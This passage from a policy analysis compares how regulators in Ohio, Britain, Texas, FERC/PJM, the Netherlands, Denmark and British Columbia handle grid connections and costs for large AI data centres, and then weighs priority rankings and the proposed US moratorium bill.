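The tariff has not kept the largest developers out of Ohio. AEP's contracts with large customers across all its territories had risen by 22% to 84 GW by October 2026, mainly because of one 10.4 GW data centre in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). That site would draw nearly twice as much power as all the projects that had signed under the tariff by February.

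Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the tariff and backed a rival settlement. The Ohio Consumers’ Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that their version would have shifted more of the cost onto households. The manufacturers' energy group joined the technology companies, and the manufacturers have since challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. They object to rules that single out one industry. A steelworks that reserves 100 MW and then closes leaves behind the same unused substation as a data centre that does so, and a rule covering every customer above a certain size would therefore be closer to equal treatment. The regulator can reply that data centres, not steelworks, caused the sudden growth in demand.

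The manufacturers also argue that minimum payments mostly help the utility. Their expert witness testified that the tariff could add several billion dollars to customers' costs, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The association has an interest in the outcome, but the incentive it describes is real, because a regulated utility earns a return on what it builds and so can profit from an optimistic forecast. Martucci's *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (2026) finds that this profit model is one of the things that make speculative projects harder to weed out.

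AEP Ohio's tariff deals mainly with wires, because customers in Ohio can choose who supplies their power. Data centres could therefore give up their own supplier and return to the utility's default service, where all customers share the cost. In August 2026 PUCO (2026) required returning data centres to give 180 days' notice, and AEP Ohio to buy their electricity separately and charge them the whole cost. AEP's utilities have also won approval for similar large-load tariffs in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia and have applied in four more states, according to Utility Dive.

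### A refundable fee in Britain

The British regulator, Ofgem, wants to discourage speculation with a single large deposit. Under the proposal in its *Curate* (2026), the developer of a data centre above 40 MW would guarantee between £237,500 and £712,500 per MW on accepting a connection offer, or £24 million to £71 million for a 100 MW site. The developer would get the money back when the site started drawing power and lose it if the project dropped out.

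Planning permission and a grid connection greatly raise the value of land in Britain, so some developers collect connections, hoping to sell one or two. Data centres account for about 73 GW of the queue for grid connections, compared with Britain's peak demand of 45 GW, and building them all would cost an implied £693 billion. At least 9 GW of them joined the queue as battery projects and later switched to data centres.

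Ofgem acknowledges that it cannot calculate the correct fee, because it has no way to value the harm speculative projects do and cannot set a market price for scarce capacity without something like an auction. Instead, it tested fees of 2.5% to 7.5% of the average construction cost of £9.5 million per MW on an imaginary 100 MW project that would otherwise return 14.7% a year. With the lowest fee and a connection in 2029, the return falls to 14.5%. With the highest fee and a connection in 2035, the return falls to 13%, and the project's value in today's money drops from £127 million to £84 million.

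Ofgem concludes that viable projects could bear this cost, and notes that developers who offer another form of security instead of cash would lose less. But because the cost comes from tying money up, it is highest for those who wait longest, including developers who are ready to build and waiting only for the network company.

A separate proposed reform could weaken the deterrent. British developers generally have to guarantee the full cost of their grid works soon after accepting an offer. In Ofgem's sample of 19 data centres, those guarantees averaged 11.2% of construction cost. The reform, which Ofgem thinks has merit, would cut the initial guarantee to an average of 0.2%. Even with the new fee, some developers might have less money at stake than now.

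There is little evidence from other countries. Spain requires €40,000 per MW, and Ofgem understands that this has had little effect on the data centre queue there. Texas has set its requirement at $50,000 and a Georgia utility appears to charge $70,000, but both schemes are too new to judge. Ofgem's proposed range is several times higher than any of these. It planned to set the amount after its consultation closed in September 2026.

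### Disclosure and emergency cuts in Texas

Texas has added disclosure and compulsory cuts. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires new customers of 75 MW or more to disclose any similar request pending elsewhere in the state, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and show that they control the site. Disclosure is a simple remedy for duplicate requests. If a developer proposes the same 500 MW project in four places, planners who do not know this will count 2,000 MW of demand, though at most 500 MW will appear.

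The law also covers the hours when no amount of money can produce more power. In an emergency, the grid operator can order large sites to switch to their backup generators or use less power, which makes blackouts in homes less likely. A voluntary programme will pay large customers to cut back before a shortage becomes that serious.

Supporters of equal treatment can accept cuts like these if the customer agreed to less reliable service in return for a lower price or an earlier connection. If the state imposes the cuts and gives nothing in return, it ranks data centres below other users.

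### What FERC ordered

American states regulate retail bills and FERC regulates the long-distance grid, so neither can impose full-cost pricing alone. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider national rules for customers above 20 MW. According to FERC, he asked whether these customers should pay for all the grid upgrades they need, and whether those willing to cut their electricity use should get faster grid-connection studies.

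FERC acted first on data centres built beside power plants. According to its summary, in December 2025 it found PJM's rules for them unclear and unreasonable, and ordered PJM to offer a choice of four services. A customer can take ordinary firm service, or a non-firm version while network upgrades are under way. It can also reserve firm capacity for only part of its demand, or reserve non-firm capacity that PJM may withdraw when the grid is short.

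Partial service brings a data centre's network charge closer to the cost of serving it. For example, the owner of a 500 MW data centre beside a 400 MW power plant could reserve 100 MW of firm grid capacity and pay the main network charge on that amount instead of 500 MW. In return, if the plant broke down, the data centre would have to shut down most of its computers or run other generators.

This works only if the site actually cuts back. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) describes how FERC in June 2026 required equipment that physically limits a site's draw. Customers who take more than they reserved will pay a penalty rate of twice the firm price. PJM wanted to end a customer's flexible service after one failure to obey an order, but FERC allows a second chance. FERC also decided that non-firm service should generally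 cost less than firm service. PJM proposed to start the new services in June 2029, and FERC urged it to move sooner.

On the same day, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large customers or propose better ones. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) describes the rules FERC had in mind for sites of 50 MW or more: studies that take 60 to 90 days, deposits that grow as a project advances, and agreements that make customers pay towards upgrades even if they never connect. The orders apply to factories as well as data centres, which avoids the manufacturers' complaint in Ohio.

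The orders did not themselves change any rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). But one commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). FERC left it to the states to prevent cost shifting on retail bills, according to its summary. Even if a grid operator correctly charges a utility for a data centre's share of a new line, the utility can therefore spread that charge across all its customers unless the state stops it.

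The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, was ahead of the other regional grid operators. FERC had approved its faster studies for large customers in January 2026 and a conditional service in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026). Howland's *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service* (2026) describes the conditional service as a flexible connection meant to get data centres online quickly. How much demand a grid can absorb on such terms depends on how often and for how long customers' power is cut.

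Five grid operators filed sweeping reforms in November (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity and clearer costs (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint review could help a data centre that brings its own power plant, because planners would see both the demand and the supply that meets it.

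### Who pays for new power plants

Better rules for wires do not increase the supply of electricity. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, has proposed that large data centres bring their own new generation or wait until PJM can serve them reliably. Under this "bring your own generation" rule, new data centres, rather than existing customers, would bear the delays caused by slow construction.

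PJM preferred a softer plan, which it called "connect and manage". A data centre could connect without new generation, but PJM would cut its supply early in a shortage. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large customers, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

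Supporters of full-cost pricing have reason to take the charge of discrimination seriously, because an old office block and a new data centre both add to the shortage on the hottest evening, and when each one connected does not change how much power it uses. Defenders of PJM's plan can answer that existing customers have paid for existing plants for years, so a newcomer who adds no supply should not have an equal claim. Whether equal treatment allows a regulator to protect existing customers this way depends on which argument one accepts.

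Some developers are supplying their own generation anyway. A project in Ohio, backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, combines roughly 10 GW of data centre demand with 10.2 GW of gas-fired plants (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). Power plants break down and need maintenance, so with only 2% to spare, the site would at times have to cut its own use or draw on the grid. To cover its full costs, it would have to pay for that backup.

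PJM planned a backstop auction to buy new supply for customers who do not build their own plants, because its ordinary market had not secured enough reserves. In January 2026 the White House and the region's governors agreed to seek more than $15 billion of new power plants through PJM. Data centres would pay for the plants built on their behalf whether or not they used them, according to the federal environmental agency (EPA, 2026).

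Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, reports that PJM expected to accept offers from 30 September, but FERC approved only part of the plan because it was concerned about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM postponed the auction. Part of the difficulty is that PJM charges utilities and other suppliers, not individual data centres. The bill reaches the right customer only if the supplier, and the state regulator where it has authority, pass it on separately.

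### A pledge without a penalty

President Trump has sought the same result through a public promise. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the new power their data centres need, to pay for the necessary grid upgrades, and to keep paying even if they do not use the electricity. They also promised to invest in local jobs and, where possible, to make their backup generators available in a shortage. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) calls the pledge a guarantee that data centres will not raise household electricity costs.

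The pledge includes no penalty, no audit and no method for calculating the full cost. In July the White House announced almost 200 more signatories, including nearly every Republican governor, but critics said the pledge was still voluntary (Guillén, 2026, *Trump expands data center power price pledge*). Energy market experts doubted from the start that it would protect households (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026, *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge*). Even a company that keeps the pledge can raise other people's bills if its data centre opens before its power plant and pushes up the regional price of electricity.

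Supporters can reply that a public promise makes binding rules easier to pass. PUCO cited the pledge in August when it made data centres pay the full cost of returning to default supply. Four of the original signatories had opposed Ohio's tariff before it took effect, and they would find it harder to oppose similar terms now. But a utility can enforce the state's order, not the pledge, so the pledge protects households only where a regulator turns it into a tariff or contract.

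### Whether the richest buyers still win

Even under a binding rule, AI companies could outbid most other users, because electricity is such a small part of their costs. Deposits also favour wealthy companies. AEP Ohio asks for less collateral from data-centre companies with strong credit ratings and large cash reserves, since they are less likely to go bankrupt. A start-up may therefore have to tie up more money than Microsoft for the same 100 MW.

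Where supply can grow, a rich buyer need not displace other users. If a data centre pays for a new plant at $90 per MWh, a foundry can keep buying power from existing plants at $50. Governments can also help poor households through bill discounts or the tax system, without deciding which industries deserve power. The cost of such a subsidy is easier to see than the cost of reserving cheap power for a favoured user.

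Those replies are much weaker when supply is fixed for several years. If a substation has 100 MW left and the next transformer arrives in 2031, higher payments only affect who connects first. A hospital cannot raise its prices to match an AI company's offer, and the AI company's payment to the grid company does not shorten the hospital's wait. A government that wants the hospital to connect before 2031 has to give it the money to compete or reserve capacity for it.

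## The case for ranking AI below other users

When a substation has no room until 2031, some users have to wait, and a queue or an auction could make a hospital one of them because it applied late or was outbid. People who would deprioritise AI consider neither a good reason, and want the order of connection to depend on what society loses while each user waits. By that standard a large AI data centre usually ranks low, because patients and tenants need power where they are, while AI companies can often do the same computing in another region.

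The argument depends on supply staying fixed for years. The law firm Slaughter and May says a connection can take up to ten years in the most crowded parts of the Dutch grid. *Akutplan for elnettet vedtaget* (Gelbjerg-Hansen, 2026) gives the same figure for some of the largest Danish projects. Both countries now rank applicants by need, and Britain uses the same method to move AI up the queue.

### Different reasons, different rankings

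A shortage of power probably does most harm when it stops a hospital, a police station or new homes from opening. That is a reason to put a short list of users first and treat everyone else equally, but not to rank an AI data centre below a biscuit factory. Norway has adopted a particularly narrow version of this approach. In June 2026 its parliament, Stortinget, passed *Lovvedtak 82* (2026), which allows the government to order grid companies to connect a customer first when national security requires it.

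Climate policy supports ranking more users above AI. A factory that replaces a gas boiler with an electric one burns less gas from the day it connects, whereas a new AI site replaces no fuel. If the power comes from wind or water, each MWh the electric boiler uses saves roughly 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A heat pump saves about three times as much, because it delivers around three units of heat for each unit of electricity, and an electric car saves even more. On this reasoning, car chargers and heat pumps should come first, then electric boilers, then AI.

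That order assumes that a data centre refused a grid connection is never built. If the developer instead builds it where gas plants supply the extra power, each MWh adds about 0.4 tonnes of CO2, twice what the electric boiler saves. Giving the boiler priority would then raise total emissions, so the climate case for ranking AI below boilers is weak. The case for ranking it below heat pumps and electric lorries remains strong, because giving them priority would still lower emissions.

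Some governments look at permanent jobs per megawatt, which puts AI data centres near the bottom. The measure ranks aluminium smelters and hydrogen plants just as low, and it ranks offices highly, though they hardly compete for power. It also counts only people who work on site, so it leaves out, for example, the staff and patients of a hospital that reads scans with software running in the data centre.

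A government may also want to reserve electricity for industries it has already decided to support. Industrial policy can justify almost any order of priority, and could put AI first in one country and last in another, so the strength of this argument depends on the merits of the particular policy.

An applicant that could go elsewhere has a weaker claim to priority, whatever the reason for ranking users. This applies more to training sites than to inference for local users or computers that a state wants within its borders.

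### The Dutch list of basic needs

The Dutch system gives priority mainly to basic services. In 2025 the local network companies had about 14,000 applications totalling 9 GW, and TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid, had more than 200 totalling 38 GW, according to Slaughter and May. Where the grid is full, applying early no longer guarantees an early connection. The energy regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), has defined three categories of project that go first.

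Network companies first connect projects that immediately free up grid capacity for others, such as a battery that charges at quiet times and supplies power in the busiest hour. ACM calls these "congestion softeners", and the most effective go first. The second category is security, which covers the armed forces, police, emergency services and hospitals. The third is basic needs, mainly housing and schools.

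In March 2025 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled in a case over an earlier version of the list. It found that ACM had the power to set priorities but had to do more to assess and justify who received them. ACM consulted on a new draft, received 106 responses and published its decision in December 2025. A sector now has to pass three tests to qualify. Going without extra capacity would have to create serious risks to national security, key public services or the functioning of Dutch society as a whole, the activity must serve a major public interest, and there must be no realistic alternative elsewhere in the European Union.

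An ordinary AI data centre would struggle to pass the first test and would almost certainly fail the last, since its owner could rent or build computers in another member state. But ACM expects to revise the list as circumstances change, and gives the debate about European sovereignty as an example. If governments came to believe they could not safely buy AI from a neighbour, supporters of domestic AI could argue for priority under the existing tests.

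The new, longer list took effect on 1 January 2026. Additions to the security category include customs, the blood supply, Europol, wastewater and highly sensitive technologies, and basic needs now include public transport, telecommunications and some gas storage. ACM received 106 responses and says it was critical of proposed additions because too broad a list would not work, so it must have turned down many requests.

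Data centres have no priority of their own. Slaughter and May describes one indirect route, in which a data centre applies jointly with a priority user and reserves the capacity exclusively for that user. A site that processes police data could qualify this way, but a company could not use a small police contract to get priority for a large commercial AI site. Everyone outside the three priority categories waits in order of application, so a factory that wants to stop burning gas waits behind an AI site that applied a day earlier.

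The same is becoming true of small businesses. Network companies used to reserve capacity for connections of up to three times 80 amps, about 55 kilowatts, which is enough for a household, a shop or a restaurant. A new café could therefore connect while a hospital stayed on the waiting list. ACM objected that the size of a connection is unrelated to its social value. According to *Priority during power grid shortage*, a guide from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, only small users with priority, such as homes and schools, may draw on the reserve since 1 July 2026. Other small users, such as cafés, join the waiting list. The new procedure should be fully working by January 2027.

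Under ranking by need, some small firms have lost the protection they had, while an AI developer that applied early has kept its place among applicants without priority. A 100 MW site has the same maximum draw as about 1,800 connections of the largest size classed as small. This result makes sense only if the purpose is to protect a few essential services and otherwise leave the market alone, rather than to put AI below other users in general.

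An AI site can also avoid some of the wait by accepting a connection that isn't guaranteed at all hours. TenneT offers a right to use the network about 85% of the time, with advance notice of the other hours. For about 1,300 hours a year, a data centre may therefore have to stop or run on its own power. This is easier for a company training a model than for one that rents space to many tenants. The rules may still change. Litigation over the priority list is under way, and Slaughter and May expects further clarification in 2027.

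### Denmark puts data centres last

In March 2026 Energinet, the state-owned company that runs Denmark's high-voltage grid, stopped signing new connection agreements. Its queue had reached 57 GW, about eight times what the country uses. The pause applied to everyone, not only data centres. B.T.'s *Regeringen vil prioritere projekter til elnettet med lov* (2026) mentions reports that it affected at least 270 projects and that plans for electric lorries had stopped. The article also recalls that the previous government had suggested that January that international data centres should go to the back of the queue.

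Energinet had drafted its own changes in *Ny model for sagsbehandling af elnettilslutninger*, which set minimum standards of readiness for projects and favoured new power plants where consumption dominated and new consumption where power plants dominated. These changes would have made better use of the grid without judging users' social worth. Politicians wanted to go further. In B.T.'s *Regeringen vil med akutplan skubbe datacentre bag i køen på elnettet* (2026), the energy minister, Samira Nawa, says the government will favour defence, health and ordinary households, and that foreign data centres will have to go to the back of the queue.

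On 29 June Nawa presented an emergency plan for the Danish electricity grid, with support from parties across parliament. Datacenter Forum's *Danish government presents emergency plan for electricity grid* (2026) lists the plan's four categories in order of priority. The first covers protected needs and critical functions of society. The second covers direct electrification, renewable energy, carbon capture, hydrogen and "other projects", and the third covers energy storage and projects that support the power system. The last is for certain very large consumers, which for now means data centres, though those that serve a critical function can move up to the first category.

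The plan puts homes and hospitals first because people depend on them, and electrification second because of the climate. Data centres come fourth and last, partly because they can usually locate elsewhere and partly because their pattern of use may strain the network. But the second category also covers "other projects", which can include businesses that replace no fossil fuel, so the climate does not explain the whole order. A simpler reading is that the fourth category is a decision about data centres in particular.

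Projects are assessed on how "grid-friendly" they are as well as by category, as Enerdata's *Danish government unveils proposal to prioritise power grid access* (2026) notes, and grid companies can refuse some requests under specific conditions. Nawa confirmed in B.T.'s *Minister om akutplan* (2026) that some projects would be refused immediately. A developer may be better off being refused than waiting at the end of a queue that never gets shorter because new homes and factories keep applying and going ahead of data centres that applied years before. Under date order, every applicant at least moves forward when somebody in front connects or gives up.

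The data centre industry's main objection is about predictability. Its trade association, Datacenter Industrien, told Datacenter Forum that Denmark could become a riskier place to invest than its neighbours and lose digital infrastructure that its companies and public services rely on. *Government proposes emergency plan to prioritise electricity grid access over data centres* (Madsen, 2026) reports that the Confederation of Danish Industry, which also speaks for manufacturers, accepted that temporary ranking might be necessary but opposed systematically placing data centres last. The confederation proposed letting large users connect directly to new wind and solar farms and to storage, which would take some of their demand off the public grid.

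Parliament passed the plan into law on 1 October 2026, with votes from parties ranging from the left-wing Red-Green Alliance to the right-wing Danish People's Party, and Energinet has been able to rank its queue since 12 October. It is uncertain how many projects will get power sooner as a result. In North Jutland and around Esbjerg, Energinet has already signed agreements for more capacity than its approved expansion plans will provide once it sets aside room for ordinary growth, Gelbjerg-Hansen reports. Even the projects ranked first in those areas may therefore have no capacity available to them.

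### A quota for AI in British Columbia

British Columbia gets most of its electricity from dams owned by a public utility, BC Hydro. The utility was legally required to serve any customer that met its conditions, in order of application. In November 2025 the province passed Bill 31, which allows exceptions to this requirement for data centres and for plants that make hydrogen for export. The province also stopped new connections for cryptocurrency mining, according to CFJC Today's *B.C. says AI and data centre projects must compete for power* (2026). Friesen's *Four provinces set different rules for data centres* (2026) compares the rules in Alberta, Quebec and Ontario.

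The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* describes AI, data centres and hydrogen exports as bringing limited social, economic or environmental benefits compared with electrifying oil and gas, mining and liquefied natural gas (LNG, gas cooled for shipping). However, the economic strategy behind the new rules names AI and quantum computing as priority sectors, as the Government of British Columbia (2026) noted when it opened the competition for power.

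Since 1 February 2026, new data centre projects of 10 MW or more in British Columbia have had to compete for a fixed amount of power. Over two years, BC Hydro may allocate 300 MW to AI data centres and 100 MW to conventional ones, with another 200 MW set aside for hydrogen exports. Anything left over from the conventional quota goes to AI. *Data centre regulation in British Columbia*, by the Canadian law firm BLG, adds that no project may have more than 145 MW and that both data centre quotas fall by half for the year from February 2028. Two projects of the maximum size would use 290 MW of the 300 MW AI quota.

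British Columbia's limit on project size will lead to more and smaller sites, which spreads the benefits but rules out the very large campuses used to train the most advanced models. Neighbouring Alberta had no such limit when it rationed 1,200 MW, and two projects took all of it, with 970 MW going to one of them.

Applicants had to deposit $25,000 per MW and be willing to cut their use at 24 hours' notice. BC Hydro then studied whether the grid could serve each site, and applicants could then change their price and the amount of power they were prepared to give up. The utility scores bids on cost, economic and community benefits, benefits to First Nations, the environment, and whether data stays under Canadian control. The process is partly an auction and partly an official ranking, but it applies only to data centres. Mining, LNG, forestry and manufacturing do not have to compete. Data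 centres that had already signed an agreement for a detailed study, or paid a design deposit, could continue under the old rules.

Under the timetable in BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections*, applicants learn the outcome in mid-September 2026. The utility does not appear to have published the winners. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether developers wanted the full 300 MW on these terms, or whether price or community benefits decided the result.

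### Five applicants for 120 MW

A hypothetical substation shows how much these systems differ. It has 120 MW free and will get no more for eight years. The applicants, in the order they applied, are an AI site that wants 100 MW, a factory that needs 30 MW to switch from gas to electricity, housing that needs 25 MW, a hospital that needs 10 MW, and a battery. The battery needs none of the 120 MW and would free another 20 MW in the busiest hour. All the applicants share one queue, and each gets its full request or nothing. If the next applicant does not fit, everyone behind it waits.

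Under first come, first served, the AI site takes 100 MW. The factory needs more than the remaining 20 MW, so it waits, and the housing, the hospital and the battery wait behind it. The hospital needs only 10 MW, and the battery would make enough room for the factory and the hospital together, but the hospital and the battery have to wait because they applied after the factory.

In the Netherlands, the battery connects first and raises the total available to 140 MW. The hospital and the housing take 35 MW, which leaves 105 MW for the other applicants in order of application date. The AI site takes 100 MW, and the factory has to wait because the remaining 5 MW is too little for it. If the factory had applied one day before the AI site, it would have connected and the AI site would have waited. The Dutch rules contain no preference between these two results.

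In Denmark, the hospital and the housing get power first, then the factory, then the battery. That leaves 75 MW, which is not enough for the AI site.

In British Columbia the result depends on whether the AI site wins the competition. A project already in the queue keeps its place while BC Hydro assesses its bid. If the AI site wins, it is still first and takes its 100 MW, as under the old rule. If it loses, BC Hydro removes it from the connection process, according to the slides for BC Hydro's *2026 CFD info session* (2026), and the other four connect. The province limits the total amount of AI it connects, but it does not move a winning AI site behind the local hospital in the queue.

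| Rule | Who connects | Who does not | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | AI site | Factory, housing, hospital, battery | 20 MW |
| Netherlands | Battery, hospital, housing, AI site | Factory | 5 MW |
| Denmark | Hospital, housing, factory, battery | AI site | 75 MW |
| British Columbia, AI site wins | AI site | Factory, housing, hospital, battery | 20 MW |
| British Columbia, AI site loses | Factory, housing, hospital, battery | AI site | 75 MW |

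The Danish order serves all the users whose needs seem most urgent, but it leaves more than half the original capacity idle. In a real queue as long as Denmark's, other projects would soon claim the idle 75 MW. In a quieter area they might not, and the grid company would be withholding power from a willing customer in case a higher-priority one applied.

Much of the damage under first come, first served also comes from the grid company being unable to pass over an applicant that does not fit, rather than from AI's place in the order. If it could do so, the hospital and the battery would connect straight after the AI site, leaving exactly 30 MW for the factory, and only the housing would wait. With a flexible connection, in which the AI site accepted 75 MW of firm capacity and agreed to give up the other 25 MW in the busiest hours, all five applicants could connect. Regulators should try both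 changes before deciding whose need is greatest, because neither requires them to compare a hospital with a data centre.

Sometimes neither will be enough. If the same substation had only 40 MW free, passing over the AI site would let the factory connect first and leave 10 MW for the hospital. Even with the battery's extra 20 MW, the housing would be 5 MW short, and the AI site could not help by reducing its demand because it would not be connected. The grid company would have to choose between the factory and the housing, and a ranking would at least give it a basis for the decision.

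### The contest over categories

Operators have an especially strong incentive to claim a better category in Denmark, because a data centre that serves a critical function moves from the last category to the first. Most large cloud sites hold some public records or hospital systems. Whether the rule requires 5% or 80% of a site's computers to do such work could change the site's wait by years. The Dutch rule is stricter because it requires exclusive use by the priority user.

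British Columbia has a similar problem with its definition of an AI data centre, which is a site where at least 10% of the electricity goes to AI tasks and the equipment that supports them. A cloud company near that threshold could move a little work in or out of the building to qualify for the quota with less competition. BC Hydro would then need to check what the servers were doing, which is much harder than reading a meter.

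Organisations have also tried to shape the lists themselves. In Denmark, the farming and food industry's association, Landbrug & Fødevarer, supported the ranking in its *Høring over forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om elforsyning* (2026), and noted that the minister would have the power to write the detailed rules. The municipalities' association, KL (2026), proposed local forums that could comment on individual applications to Energinet. Each request is reasonable, but a system that responds to all of them will favour applicants with good lobbyists, especially large technology companies, which can afford the best ones.

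Ranking requests by date also invites manipulation, through speculative requests. Who writes the priority list and who can challenge it seem to matter most. ACM is independent of ministers, its tests are public, and the tribunal made it go back and justify its choices. That record is good evidence against the claim that ranking by need inevitably becomes a trade in favours. It is weaker evidence for Denmark, where a minister will set many of the details. A short list is also easier to defend than four categories that cover the whole economy.

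### Clean power for gas producers

British Columbia's exemptions are harder to defend on climate grounds. An AI company has to compete for hydropower, while an LNG plant can apply for it in the ordinary way. The province compares AI with the electrification of fossil fuel industries. Electrification can cut emissions, because an existing gas plant that runs its compressors on hydropower burns less of its own gas. But the exemption covers these industries as a whole, including new plants that don't replace anything, and buyers abroad still burn the gas.

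An AI developer that loses the competition may also generate its own power. BLG mentions natural gas as one option for sites without a grid supply, although federal clean electricity rules could complicate it. The province could then be supplying hydropower to a gas exporter while a data centre burns gas. Electrified gas plants pollute less, so some of the benefit would remain, but this would be an odd result for a policy that the province presents partly as a way to reduce emissions.

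The exemption is easier to justify as industrial policy. According to BLG, the province considers that data centres generally bring fewer jobs and less revenue than natural resource projects. Voters may reasonably prefer an industry that already employs them to one that might. A government that wanted to rank applicants by their effect on the climate would use a different test, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided per MWh, and apply it to mines and gas plants as well as to AI. None of the three systems does this. Under such a test, a mine that replaced diesel trucks would rank high, while the developer of a new gas export terminal would have to show why the terminal should come before an AI site.

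### Whether ranking weakens the pressure to build

A shortage soon becomes a political emergency if it delays hospitals and new homes, but it may not if it delays only foreign data centres. Once a government has looked after the users voters care about, it has less reason to spend money and political effort on new power lines, and the ranking may stay in place after the crisis that justified it has ended.

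Several of the Danish parties that voted for the law share this worry. The energy ministry's announcement, *Bredt flertal har stemt for akutplanen for elnettet* (Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet, 2026), includes statements from each of them. The Liberals say that ranking must not become the new normal and want early talks on expanding the high-voltage grid. The Conservatives call the law temporary crisis legislation and secured fixed dates for reviewing it. Grid companies have a year to develop new kinds of connection, and in 2027 the parties will discuss whether the minister should be able to require them to.

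Denmark's recent history suggests that connecting applicants in date order is not much better at getting lines built than ranking AI below other users. Energinet used date order until 2026 and still expanded too slowly, even though the shortage affected well-liked applicants such as lorry operators and factories as well as data centres. In August, after months of criticism, the chairman dismissed Energinet's chief executive, so the pressure continued even after the emergency plan was agreed.

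Dutch network companies must keep expanding the grid even while they turn applicants away. This duty is worth more than a promise that ranking will be temporary, because a customer can go to court over it. It gives applicants at the bottom of the list, including AI companies, a claim against the network company while they wait, though it does not by itself get a new substation built sooner.

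## The case for pausing new data centres

A pause, or moratorium, on new data centres stops approvals, construction or grid connections until a fixed date or until a government has done something it promised to do. It goes further than giving data centres low priority, which still lets them connect once everyone ahead of them has power. Many governors and local officials want a pause to allow time to write rules on costs, water and siting. Other supporters, led in the US Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders, want to slow down AI itself. A pause can achieve one of these aims without advancing the other.

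### Time to write the rules

A data centre may use the grid for decades, often on terms set when it was approved. If a state plans to tighten those terms next year, every project it approves before then may escape the new ones, and developers who expect the change will hurry to apply. In the invented region with average pricing, a new 1 GW site cost other customers $252 million a year, or about $3 billion over a twelve-year contract. A one-year halt that ended in a full-cost tariff would spare them all of it, but would delay the site's services by a year. The developer would pay the $3 billion instead, which most people would think fairer, though the saving would not be a net gain to society.

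The best evidence for this argument comes from Ohio, where AEP Ohio used its halt to design its tariff and very large developers still came. But that halt lasted 28 months, and many of the pauses states proposed in 2026 would last only a year.

Some governments also cannot change the law quickly. The Texas legislature holds a regular session only every two years. When the state's chief utility regulator asked it for more authority over data centres in July 2026, the next one was six months away.

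A state could instead approve projects on condition that any later rules apply to them. If the unsettled question is the price of power, this would achieve most of what a pause would. Lenders might hesitate to finance a site on unknown terms, but the richest companies could go ahead. Conditional approval works less well for siting and water, since nobody can move a finished building away from a school or a dry aquifer.

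### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres in March 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's office, describes the purpose as slowing AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The findings at the start of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* are mostly about jobs and safety. They include a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and an estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

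Pausing new data centres is an obvious way to slow AI development, because companies have made models more capable partly by training them on more chips. A building with hundreds of thousands of chips is also hard to hide, so inspectors can detect it more easily than a new idea for improving training.

The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 MW if they deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool their hardware with liquid. Ordinary racks usually draw less than 10 kilowatts, while one of Nvidia's GB200 cabinets needs about 180, including its share of cooling and other overhead. Any modern AI site above 20 MW would therefore qualify, and so would some liquid-cooled scientific supercomputers that do little AI work. A 20 MW site can power about 8,000 of Nvidia's chips, a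 fiftieth as many as a 1 GW site.

Under the bill, existing data centres could keep running, but their owners could not upgrade them, and builders would have to stop work on sites already under construction. The bill does not define an upgrade, but it counts server racks as part of a data centre, so replacing old chips with new ones might be illegal.

Building could resume only after Congress passed laws that guaranteed several outcomes. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release. Policies would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or take subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and have the consent of the communities they affect. One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium.

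Congress could write some of these rules fairly quickly, but no law can guarantee that AI displaces nobody. The list of conditions is not binding, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. AI companies can now build data centres without a new law, but under the moratorium they would have to wait for Congress to pass one, which would give them a strong reason to accept regulation. However, whoever could block a new law, perhaps a minority in the Senate, could keep the moratorium in place long after the reasons for it had gone.

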